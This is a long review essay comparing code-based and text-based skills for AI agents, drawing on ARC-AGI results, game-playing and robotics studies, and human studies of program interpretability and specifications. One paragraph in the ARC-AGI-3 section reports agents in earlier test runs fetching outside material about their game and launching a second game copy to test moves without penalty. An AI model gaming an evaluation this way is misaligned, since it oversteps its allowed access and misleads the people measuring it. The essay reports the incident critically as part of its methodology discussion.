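A brute-force program search won the first ARC competition in 2020 by solving 19% of the puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% at the time. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) reports that by October 2024, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 21% by answering directly, and GPT-4o about half that. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, reached 43% with GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and testing them on the examples.

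The same model did about four times as well when it wrote programs, though it also had far more attempts. Greenblatt found that accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as many programs. Knoop and Chollet estimated that solving ARC this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

Chollet, who created ARC, argued that language models retrieve patterns they have memorised and can't adapt to even slightly unfamiliar problems. He thought that scaling them up wouldn't fix this, and that progress would require combining neural networks with program search. The network would suggest which programs to try, while the search would provide exactness.

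Frontier models in 2026 score above 90% on both the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. About two years earlier, Li and colleagues' combined system reached 56.75% on the original set's public puzzles.

These scores rule out the strong form of Chollet's claim, that general-purpose language models would stay stuck on ARC. They don't tell us whether he was right about the need for program search, because it is hard to know how the models reach their answers. Earlier systems were easy to classify. The 2020 winner and Greenblatt's system wrote programs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered directly, and Li and colleagues' system did one and then the other. A current model could get a grid right in any of these ways:

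- by writing the grid with little or no reasoning beforehand
- by stating a rule in words, trying it on the examples, and then applying it to the new input
- by writing code, and running it if the test allows

ARC answers are scored only on the final grid, so the score is the same however the model reached it. The model's full reasoning would be some evidence of how it did so, but AI companies generally don't publish it.

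The middle option, in which a model states a rule and tests it on the examples, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It has every feature of induction that mattered in the older experiments, including the check. But the model applies the rule itself instead of running it as code, so it may apply the rule wrongly, or write down one rule and follow another. Knoop and Chollet described o1 as searching and backtracking through its own written reasoning, so the distinction was already becoming less clear by 2024.

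Li and colleagues' finding still holds for what they tested, a small model trained to produce only one kind of output. A frontier model may not have the same split between puzzles that suit programs and puzzles that suit direct answers. If the 2026 models combine both methods internally, their scores further support combining them. If they mostly answer directly, then enough training has made the separate program writer unnecessary for these puzzles, as the theory about unlimited data would predict.

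ARC-AGI-1 no longer helps much in deciding between these possibilities. A system that scores above 90% fails fewer than 40 of 400 puzzles, so methods have little room to differ, and a difference of a few puzzles could easily be luck. A useful repeat of the experiment would give one current model the same unsolved tasks twice with equal computation, asking once for code only and once for answers only. The tasks would have to be harder than ARC's grids. Even the interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3 may not be hard enough, because the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) already lists a score of 99.9% on them.

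## Do agents perform better when they must write their skills as code?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games instead of fixed puzzles. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and a set of available actions but gets no instructions, and has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people who are new to the game, so it helps to predict what an action will do before taking it. An agent can record how it thinks the game works as notes in English or as an executable world model, a program that predicts how the game will respond.

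### Notes or a running model?

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent that had to maintain such a program, keep simplifying it, and test it against everything it had seen. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, it scored 58.12 out of 100 on the 25 public games, but this didn't show which of the three requirements mattered. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, then added them one at a time, which gave four versions of a simpler agent:

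- **Text:** the agent keeps a written description of the game.
- **Executable:** it also maintains a program that simulates the game and another that plans moves, organised however it likes.
- **Simplification:** it also gets regular prompts to replace special cases in its code with shared rules.
- **Replay checks:** it also gets a fixed structure for its programs and ready-made tools for testing them against past observations.

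All four versions run on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and can write and run Python at any time. The text version can write a short script to work out a tricky move, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator. The experiment therefore measures the effect of requiring a lasting program, and doesn't measure how an agent would perform without code.

The main replay tool checks the agent's simulator against every recorded attempt, from the first level to the current one. It rebuilds the attempt's starting position in the simulator, where all 4,096 cells must match the recorded grid, and then replays the recorded actions one by one. After each action, the simulator must show the same status as the recording (won, lost or still going), and if the level is still going, the whole grid must match again. A second tool tests whether the planning program can solve each completed level inside the simulator.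 These tests use no actions in the real game, but they cover only situations the agent has already met. The prompts told the agent to run them after every change, but nothing forced it to.

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Executable | Simplification | Replay checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
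| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring agents to write their skills as code didn't reliably help by itself. With GPT-5.5, the plain executable version did worse than text at both effort settings. Prompts to simplify raised the score in three settings and lowered it in the weakest one, perhaps because constant rewriting damages a still incomplete model of the game.

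The version with replay checks came first in all four settings. If the four versions were equally good, any given one would do that about once in 256 experiments, so this is probably not luck. The size of the lead is much less certain. Each version played each game once, and with 25 games, a single game can move the average by up to 4 points. Two of the four leads over the next-best version were smaller than that, at 0.62 and 1.69 points. The version with replay checks can also have a bad run. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, it scored 4.76 on a game where the text version scored 90.56.

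The lead also can't be attributed to replay checks alone, because that version received templates and helper programs too, and Rodionov didn't test the checks without the simplification prompts.

### More checking or more reasoning?

Replay checks used 1.82 to 3.26 times as many tokens as the text version, weighted by price. Extra reasoning gained points with far fewer additional tokens. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, going from text to the full set of requirements raised the score from 58.85 to 65.64 and token use from 63 million to 205 million. Keeping the text version and raising the effort setting instead brought the score to 72.51 and token use to 68 million.

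Rodionov later compared the text and replay versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after some changes to the software that applied to both.

| Version and effort | Score | Levels unsolved (of 183) | Actions | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 |
| Replay checks, extra high | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
| Text, maximum | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Replay checks, maximum | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

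At maximum effort, the text version completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human total of 17,135. A strong enough agent can therefore finish these games without a lasting simulator, although having one still saved actions.

These scores don't measure how well the agents would do on unfamiliar games. The public games are an easier demonstration set, and ARC-AGI-3's designers keep other games hidden to test whether a system generalises. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agents, but a model could still recognise a game from its grid.

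The names were hidden because, in earlier test runs, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without penalty. Rodionov found that simpler agents with fewer instructions were more likely to do this. Such leaks could have made the text version look better than it was, so it matters that both papers leave out the results from the setup that allowed them.

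### Code that checks moves, or chooses them

A program can do a much smaller job than simulating a game. In a chess competition between language models, 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, came from illegal moves. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had the same model write its own legal-move checkers for 145 text-based games. The model writes one function that proposes moves and another that judges whether a move is legal, and improves them in a loop:

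1. The system keeps all versions of the code in a tree and picks one to improve. It favours versions whose moves are mostly legal, but chooses with some randomness so that less-tested versions get a turn.
2. The chosen version plays ten copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, stopping if it makes an illegal move or crashes.
3. The language model receives up to five of the failed steps with their error messages and rewrites the code. If the checker approved an illegal move, the model revises both functions. If the checker had correctly rejected the move, the model revises only the function that proposes moves.
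4. The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

This took 14.5 rounds on average, and 64 for chess. Every finished checker had a perfect record in new test games. The 145 games include nine versions of the number puzzle 2048, so they are less varied than 145 separate games would be. Lou and colleagues also left out nine games in which players communicate in free text, such as Mafia and Codenames. A move in Mafia can be anything a player might say to the others, so a legality checker would rule out very few moves.

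During play, Flash suggests a move and the checker tests it. If the move is illegal, Flash gets a warning and tries again. On 16 one-player games, the checker raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, above the 0.707 of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 16 two-player games, Flash with checkers won 56% of its matches against Pro and lost 38%.

For the one-player games, Lou and colleagues also had Flash write a complete policy, a program that chooses every move without calling a language model. The search now scored each version of the code by

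$$H = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it makes an illegal move} \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the reward at the end of the game, between 0 and 1. The average final score was 0.939, which corresponds to a reward of about 0.88. In the evaluation the programs averaged 0.870, so they hadn't merely memorised their practice games.

GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort averaged 0.844 on the same games. It did better than the program on five games, worse on three and the same on eight, so the program's higher average comes from larger margins in fewer games. GPT-5.2 also played each game only five times in this setting, compared with 20 for the program. More importantly, the program was developed over up to 256 rounds of practice with the reward as feedback, and GPT-5.2 had no comparable practice. The result is good evidence that practice can be stored as code that is cheap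 to run, and weaker evidence that code plays better than a model with the same experience. Running the program costs almost nothing, while the GPT-5.2 runs, with and without reasoning, cost about $640.

Two-player games are harder to reduce to a policy of this kind. A good move depends on how the opponent will reply, so the program usually has to search ahead during the game, which requires a simulator.

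### Code that simulates the game

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the simulator. The model receives a game's written rules and records of five complete games, then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position, award points and detect the end of the game. The system turns each recorded step into tests and returns any errors to the model, which revises the code until it passes every test or the budget runs out.

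A standard algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses this code to play. Before each move it runs 1,000 simulations of how the game might continue, concentrating on the moves that have gone well so far. It played against Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, which had the same rules and records but picked its moves directly.

The search with model-written code beat Gemini in all five games where players can see everything, including two that Lehrach and colleagues invented so that the model couldn't know them from training. It also played about as well as the same search with the game's real code, so mistakes in the simulator did little to weaken its play.

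Hidden cards make the task harder, because the search must account for the cards an opponent might hold. For these games, the model also writes a function that generates a possible history of the game, including the hidden deals. The system tests each history by running it through the simulator and checking that it produces what the player saw. A history that passes is possible, but it may not be likely. With this addition, the search matched or beat Gemini in four of five card and bargaining games.

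The method reached its limits with gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages with special cases. After 500 calls to the model, the code was still wrong on between a fifth and a quarter of the test steps. Errors this frequent ruin a search that looks far ahead, because they build up just as they do in a program with many steps. If the simulator is right on 75% of steps and its errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 6% of the time. At the 99.8% accuracy it reached on Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, it would do so about 98% of the time. The system still did better than Gemini at gin rummy, but mostly because Gemini repeatedly forfeited games by failing to give a valid move.

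*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) repeats the main result on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but finds that passing all the tests on randomly played games doesn't show that a simulator is good enough to play with. Random players seldom reach the positions that decide a serious game, so these tests can miss an error in a rarely used rule.

Code had a much clearer advantage here than in Rodionov's experiment, probably because the alternative was weaker. Gemini had to choose a move without running any code, while Rodionov's text version could write a script at any time. The search also ran 1,000 simulations for every move. Much of the gain in the board games may therefore come from being able to run code at all, which a capable coding agent can do without maintaining a simulator.

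### Reusing code over many episodes

Rodionov's agents started each game with an empty workspace, so a program had only one game to save more work than it took to write. In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep their functions over 200 episodes. After every ten episodes, a coding agent in their SpeedRunner system searches the records with scripts and adds, edits or deletes functions. They compared SpeedRunner with an agent that had no memory, one that kept written advice in its prompt, and earlier systems that add functions without revising old ones.

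With GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, SpeedRunner's clearest gain was on BabyAI, a grid world where the agent picks up one object and then goes to another. Success rose from about 67% to nearly 100%, and the agent wrote about an eighth as much text per episode as the one without memory. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school science tasks, SpeedRunner did about as well as written advice and used fewer tokens. It did best in the survival game Crafter, but no method unlocked 30% of the achievements on average.

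Storing skills as code didn't automatically make an agent cheaper. ASI, an earlier system, became more expensive as its library grew. On Crafter, Voyager accumulated an average of 1,077 functions, which rarely called one another, while SpeedRunner had about 22. The savings seem to depend on revising and merging functions, which takes extra work.

The results changed with models that were already better at these tasks. With Gemini-3-Flash, written advice led to higher final success than SpeedRunner on all three benchmarks, and with Qwen-3.5-27B it did so on ScienceWorld. SpeedRunner still used far fewer tokens. On Crafter, it cut calls to Gemini by 94%, and Huang and colleagues suspect that it left too many decisions to functions that couldn't react to events such as a zombie attack.

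That explanation is plausible but incomplete. When the researchers doubled the number of zombies in tests with GPT-5.4-mini, written advice stopped helping, but SpeedRunner still improved on the agent without memory. Fixed functions can evidently cope with some surprises if the library includes a good response. The functions may lack the judgement of a strong model that assesses each situation afresh.

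### What agents do with the functions they are given

People can also write the functions, so an agent doesn't have to discover them. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 general robot skills and expert functions for five simulated tasks, such as hanging up a tool and inserting a USB-C plug. Each agent wrote a program and revised it twice after seeing how it performed. The study shows how models differ in using the same library, but it doesn't compare code with text because all the agents wrote code.

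| Model | First program, success | After two revisions | New code in first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, extra high effort | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |

Programs written by people succeeded 82% of the time. The agents that improved most had usually written more new code, while the others mostly recombined what was in the library. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models stay within the skills experts give them, while stronger models build on them. The evidence comes from a handful of models, and writing new code may be more a sign of ability than a cause of success.

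Separate functions also made mistakes easier to locate. In another experiment, Opus 5 succeeded 25% of the time when feedback covered only the outcome of each attempt, and 52% when it also covered the result of each skill. On the tool-hanging task, the agent that saw only outcomes kept adjusting the robot's final reach, although the mistake was in an earlier estimate of where the wrench's ring was. Seeing each skill's return value raised success from 7% to 90%. But on the syringe-packing task, where the final scene makes a mistake obvious, success was 90% with outcomes alone and 50% when feedback also covered each skill.

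Existing code can also hold an agent back. Some agents first learned a task with exact object positions and then had to switch to camera images. They tended to patch their old programs instead of rethinking them. This worked well for threading, where they reached 86%, compared with 2% for agents that had used images from the start. In tool hanging, they reached only 16%, while the agents that had started with images reached 63%.

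*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks across a wider range of areas, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each skill contains written instructions and may include scripts, so the results can't separate the value of code from that of text. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills written by people raised average success from 33.9% to 50.5%. Many of the tasks that gained most came with working scripts and well-chosen default settings.

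In the three combinations tested, agents that first wrote their own skills did 8 to 12 points worse than agents with no skills. Some never opened what they had written, some put effort into writing skills when they needed it for the task, and some followed instructions that were stated confidently but wrong. The good results with human-written skills therefore aren't evidence for systems that build their own skill libraries.

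Even good skills hurt performance on 13 of the 87 tasks, typically by prescribing an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the benchmark has changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that its 87 tasks include only 79 of the 86 used in an earlier study, and that some of those 79 have since changed.

### Which tasks suit code?

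Much depends on how often the agent will use the code. If writing and testing a function costs $W$, and each use saves $s$ compared with having the model do the step itself, the function pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{W}{s}$$

uses. Suppose a function costs as much to write as 20 direct attempts, and a call costs a tenth of an attempt. Each call then saves 0.9 of an attempt, and the function breaks even on its 23rd use. A legal-move checker for chess passes that point within a single game. An ARC-AGI-3 simulator may never reach it, because the agent keeps rewriting it as new levels add new rules, and then throws it away.

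Writing skills as code also works better when the agent doesn't have to rely on its own judgement to find mistakes. A game rejects an illegal move immediately, and a predicted grid can be checked against the recorded one. When a robot misses a hook, the failure is much less informative because the error could be in any of several earlier steps.

The rule must also be one that agents can express in code. Chess rules are easy to express in Python, gin rummy's scoring can barely be expressed, and a persuasive speech in Mafia can't be. In the syringe task, the agents could have written code to keep the syringe clear of the container's edges, but without expert functions none of them built a general model of possible collisions. The obstacle there wasn't Python but the agents' poor understanding of how the shapes restricted the robot's movement, which writing code doesn't correct.

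### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

The lead of Rodionov's replay version over the text version shows no steady trend across models. At the lower and higher effort settings respectively, it was 5.0 and 13.1 points with GPT-5.4, 6.8 and 2.3 with GPT-5.5, and 6.6 and 2.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol leads had little room to be larger, because the text version already scored above 92. At extra high effort, the replay version closed 8% of the text version's gap to a perfect score with GPT-5.5 and 87% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The lead in points could therefore shrink simply because the games are too easy, and harder games might bring it back.

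Some gains should shrink with better models, because they come from correcting mistakes that those models seldom make. The results for legal-move checkers and game simulators come from Gemini 2.5, now several generations old. On the one-player games in *AutoHarness*, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.2's score from 0.635 to 0.844 without any code, closing most of its gap with the program.

An agent's ability matters less when people write its skills. Of the 18 combinations in *SkillsBench*, the six with the highest success without skills gained an average of 13.4 points when given them, the middle six 19.2 and the bottom six 17.2. The weakest combination gained only 4.1, so an agent still needs some ability to benefit much from skills. In robotics, stronger models got more out of the same library. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, the strongest model on app tasks was the one that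 did better with code than with text.

Reusing skills written as code has reduced token use more consistently than it has raised success rates. SpeedRunner used the fewest output tokens with all three models that Huang and colleagues tried, even on benchmarks where agents given written advice solved more tasks. They couldn't afford to test flagship models, so the trade-off between success and cost is unknown for those models.

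## Do people understand programs better than neural models?

Another argument for code is that people can understand it, but researchers claim this much more often than they test it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested the specifications on anyone but the papers' authors. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which presents a short program that controls a simulated racing car, says that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments".

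Experiments can test whether people understand programs better than neural models, but only if understanding is defined precisely. It could mean being able to predict a system's output, find a fault in the system, or say what it will never do. A person can be good at one of these and bad at another.

### Predicting the output

Most of the studies on prediction concern policies, the rules by which an agent picks its next action. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, trained neural networks to play the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man and fitted decision trees to the networks' choices. The tree doesn't receive the screen. It receives 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and a typical path through it goes like this:

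1. Feature 13 is 6.81, which is above 0.81, so go right.
2. Feature 7 is 0.00, which is below 1.97, so go left.
3. Feature 11 is 11.71, which is below 20.08, so go left again and take action 7.

Anyone can follow these steps, but the features have no stated meaning, so a person watching the game couldn't predict the next move without the 16 numbers. Qian and colleagues had 50 people work out the tree's action in four cases and recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. The participants didn't try to predict the original network's actions, so even a perfect score would show only that people can follow a tree when given its inputs.

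*Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) includes a similar test of logic programs extracted from neural policies. The test has 144 questions, each with two possible answers and a "don't know" option. Accuracy was above 50% throughout, but this only shows that people did better than guessing, and the paper calls the study minimal. It doesn't compare the logic programs with any other kind of explanation of the same networks, so neither study supports the claim that programs are easier to predict.

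Other work replaces the test with something easier to run. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), 19 AI experts looked at four kinds of policy for the game Pong and chose the one they found most interpretable. The instructions told them that they didn't have to read the policies carefully. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) estimates interpretability by computer instead of asking people. It found that no one kind of policy had the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task. Its conclusions are similar to those of user studies, which is encouraging, but a measure that people trust because it matches user studies can't be much better evidence than those studies.

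People can easily predict what a program as small as `shorten` will do, and no study is needed to show this. A circuit graph of a language model covers only one answer, so it helps much less in predicting the model's output for the next input. It is less clear whether people would better predict a program with thousands of lines or a language model they had simply seen handle a few hundred names.

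### Finding a fault

A language model's written reasoning is the closest thing to source code that most users get. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well 50 people could find mistakes in it. GPT-5 solved problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering, and laid out its reasoning in six formats. The researchers planted one mistake in some of the solutions, and participants had to point to the faulty step or report that there was none.

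| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

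The plan was the most popular format but one of the worst for finding mistakes. This is a good reason to doubt surveys that ask experts which policy looks most interpretable. The same problem may apply to code, since people could like a program for its tidy division into functions without being any better at checking it.

The percentages are imprecise. Each participant judged one problem in all six formats, so each rate comes from at most 50 answers, and the differences in false alarms amount to a few people. Someone who found a mistake in one version may also have known where to look in the next, although the random order should have spread this advantage evenly across formats. The factual problems had planted mistakes only in the subproblem and template formats, so those two rows are harder to compare with the rest. None of these limitations accounts for the 38-point gap between plain reasoning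 and plans.

Lim and colleagues didn't test code, so their study doesn't show whether faults are easier to find in programs. Code has an advantage in that readers can run one function alone. But the mistakes planted in the study were all wrong calculations or false premises, which sit in a particular step, while many faults in programs are missing cases. For example, `shorten` mishandles "Ludwig van Beethoven" because it has no line for names like his, so a reader who checks every line will find nothing wrong.

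### Saying what a system will never do

People did worst when they had to consider every possible input or plan, as they must to rule a behaviour out. Siu and colleagues tested this with signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold over time. A formula can require, for example, that an agent keep away from its opponents at every step, or that it reach a flag within the first ten steps.

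The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a small grid and a specification for the blue team. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan could meet it and still lose.

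Suppose the specification requires blue to avoid red at all times and reach the flag by step ten. A reader can easily imagine a winning plan that meets both requirements, but the specification is invalid because blue could also meet them by reaching the flag and staying there, without winning.

People answered correctly 45% of the time on average. Half the specifications were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time could expect to score about 50%.

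Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted a specification that allowed blue to lose. They misjudged such specifications more often than not, although they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

Whether participants saw a raw formula, an indented English translation or a decision tree made no detectable difference, although they preferred the English. The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

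In *STL*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to teach people to do better. Average accuracy was 65% and didn't differ significantly between people given active learning exercises, those given exercises with feedback, and those given neither.

Neither study included a neural policy, so the results don't show that specifications are harder to understand than networks. Someone with only a network's weights could hardly do better than guess. But the results do undermine the weaker and more common claim that people can check a system because its rules are written in logic.

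Judging a single run seems easier. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier study in which people decided whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy. Those participants all had some training and only two answers to choose from, so the size of the difference means little.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses this to spare the user from reading formulas. The user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and can answer questions in plain language. Each label rules out every candidate formula that disagrees with it, which can quickly narrow down millions of candidates. This is much like asking a spreadsheet user about a three-word name. The method helps people who know what they want but can't write it in logic, though it can't guarantee that they would approve of every run the final formula allows.

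### Why readable parts don't make a readable whole

The simplest obstacle to understanding a program library is its size. A person who spent two minutes on each of the 1,077 functions in Voyager's Crafter library would need 36 hours to read them all once, and would have forgotten the first ones by the end. The library also contains about 579,000 pairs of functions that might interfere with each other, compared with 231 in SpeedRunner's much smaller library.

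Special cases can also interact when there are only two of them. Suppose a programmer adds these rules to the names program, to run before `shorten`:

- If there is a comma, swap the text on either side of it, so that "Hopper, Grace" becomes "Grace Hopper".
- If the name ends in "Sr.", remove it.

Both rules are sensible and easy to read, but in this order the first rule changes "Bill Gates, Sr." to "Sr. Bill Gates". This leaves nothing at the end for the second rule to remove, and the program prints "S. Gates". Running the rules in the opposite order gives "B. Gates". With ten special cases that can each apply or not, a reader has to consider 1,024 combinations, none of which are written out in the program.

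Arithmetic can hide interactions in a single line. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes programs that choose which job a workshop should do next, and calls them more interpretable than neural policies, although it leaves studies with people to future work. One of its rules gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

$$1.00 + 0.79\,LD - 0.84\,AM + 1.20\,AO - 0.84\,JD - 1.84\,ST > 0$$

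where each pair of letters stands for a measurement of the current situation. $AO$ reflects how many operations are available and $ST$ how much their times vary. It is true that high $AO$ favours the rule and high $ST$ counts against it. But if $AO$ and $ST$ are both 1 and the rest are 0, the total is 0.36 and the rule applies. If $AM$ also rises to 1, the total is −0.48 and it doesn't. A person can calculate this for any given case, but can't easily say in advance when the workshop will switch rules.

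People also have trouble seeing which parts matter. Lim and colleagues showed participants solutions of about four steps and asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was poor in every format, at 0.11 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

### A misleading name

Readers cope with size by relying on names, since a descriptive name saves them from opening the function. Here is the faulty version of the names program again, this time with its original function name:

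```python
def last_word(name):
    return name.split()[1]

def shorten(name):
    return initial(name.split()[0]) + " " + last_word(name)
```

A reviewer who reads `shorten` sees an initial, a space and the last word, as the task requires, and both examples pass. The reviewer has no particular reason to look at `last_word`, and even someone who does may read `[1]` as correct because they expect the last word from the function's name. Renaming the function `second_word` would expose the mistake without changing the program's behavior.

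A function's name can also be wrong about the world even when the code does what its author intended. If a programmer names a correct function for returning the last word `surname`, the code looks fine, but the name implies that the last word is always the whole surname. That is false for two-word surnames such as van Beethoven. The risk grows when a language model chooses the names, as it does in LILO, because a name can then sound plausible without anybody having checked it.

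Readers rely on labels most when a program calls a neural model. In the mug program, `check(m, "Is this mug blue?")` looks as clear as any other line, but the answer may depend more on lighting than on colour. A reader who doubts that `last_word` does what its name says can read its code, but for `check` there are only model weights to inspect.

### Are symbols any clearer than weights?

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth uses this problem to argue against the idea that symbolic models are easier to understand. He starts with a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks clear, but its labels are not part of the mathematics. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature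 and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replace the labels, the model has the same content but looks much more like a neural network.

For Wentworth, interpretability means connecting the symbols inside a model to things in the world, which philosophers call grounding. Calling a node "tree" doesn't establish that it responds to trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem in a causal model as in a neural network. He adds that neural networks at least make our ignorance obvious, because their parts don't come with names that suggest we understand them.

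The names program is a fair test of the argument. Here it is with its labels removed:

```python
def f1(x):
    return x[0] + "."

def f2(x):
    return x.split()[-1]

def f3(x):
    return f1(x.split()[0]) + " " + f2(x)
```

Anyone who knows Python can still work out that `f3("Plato")` gives "P. Plato", because the language fixes the meaning of `split` and `[-1]`. Understanding the program therefore didn't depend entirely on the labels. But without them its purpose is unclear. Nothing indicates that the inputs are people's names or that the last word is meant to be a surname, so the reader can predict the output but can't tell whether it is right.

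The decision trees of Qian and colleagues fit this distinction, since knowing what the inputs mean matters much more for finding faults in a tree than for following its steps. A person can trace the Ms. Pac-Man tree through its numbered features without being able to judge whether its rules make sense. The inputs for the game LunarLander are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so a reader could notice that a rule fires the engine at the wrong moment.

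The capture-the-flag results are a problem for both sides. The symbols stood for things on a grid that participants could see, and one format put everything in English, yet accuracy was still 45%. Grounded labels evidently aren't enough to make a system understandable, and they may even make it harder to understand. Siu and colleagues describe older studies in which trained computer scientists read specifications about familiar things and used everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic.

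The best objection to Wentworth, made in a comment on his essay, is that symbolic models can also be too large to understand. A symbolic model with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than a neural network that needs five thousand for the same task. But if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, the difference hardly matters, because nobody will understand either model.

### Would the alternatives be clearer at scale?

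Some writers on AI safety think the alternatives to large neural networks would be no easier to understand, and might be harder. They argue that intelligence may require huge numbers of simple connected units, because animals became intelligent by acquiring more neurons, and simple neural networks overtook the specialised vision and translation systems that researchers had spent decades building. Among systems built from such units, today's networks are relatively convenient to study, because they compute in a fixed order and researchers can copy and rerun them exactly, which isn't possible with a brain or with most designs modelled closely on one. These writers also think the difficulty comes mostly from the subject matter. Any system that predicted human text as well as GPT-4 would have to encode an enormous amount about the world, so it would be hard to understand in any form.

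The first step is weaker now that networks write programs. A neural network may be needed to find a good program, but the program can then run without it, as the game-playing policies in *AutoHarness* did. The point about subject matter is stronger. A program that handled every naming custom in the world would be long because the customs are complicated, and rewriting a network as code wouldn't make them simpler.

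But subject matter can't be the whole explanation. The capture-the-flag game was very simple, and its specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, yet people still couldn't tell what the specifications guaranteed. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of complexity within that range, so part of the difficulty is reasoning about all possible cases, even when the specification is short.

Defenders of symbolic systems reply that nobody needs to understand a whole system at once. A game engine or the software that renders an animated film is too large for one person to understand in full, yet teams inspect and revise such programs a piece at a time. Critics answer that variables in large programs also come to represent something other than what their names suggest, and that many ordinary bugs are mismatches of this kind.

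None of the human studies here had people revise one part of a large system and then predict what the whole would do, so none of them tests the defenders' reply. The reply is most convincing when the parts affect each other only through their inputs and outputs. A reviewer can check `last_word` without opening any other function if it uses only the name it receives, but if it also reads a setting that twenty other functions can change, the reviewer has to read those functions too.

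## What can be tested or proved about a component, and does it hold for the whole?

People misjudge code and specifications often enough that it makes sense to let software do some of the checking. Software can test a component on a few chosen examples or on thousands of random inputs, or prove that it behaves correctly on every input. A proof is the strongest of these, but a proof about one component doesn't automatically hold for a system that contains it.

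### From examples to proof

An example test runs a function on one input and compares the output with a known answer. The two pairs in the names task can serve as example tests, but the faulty version of `last_word`, which takes the second word, passes both.

To check inputs that nobody has listed, a programmer has to state what the function should do in general. A specification for `shorten` could have two parts:

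- Precondition: the input contains at least one word.
- Postcondition: the output is the first character of the input's first word, then a full stop and a space, then the input's last word.

The output always has exactly two words. Python's `split` returns words with no spaces inside them, so the only space in the output is the one that `shorten` adds.

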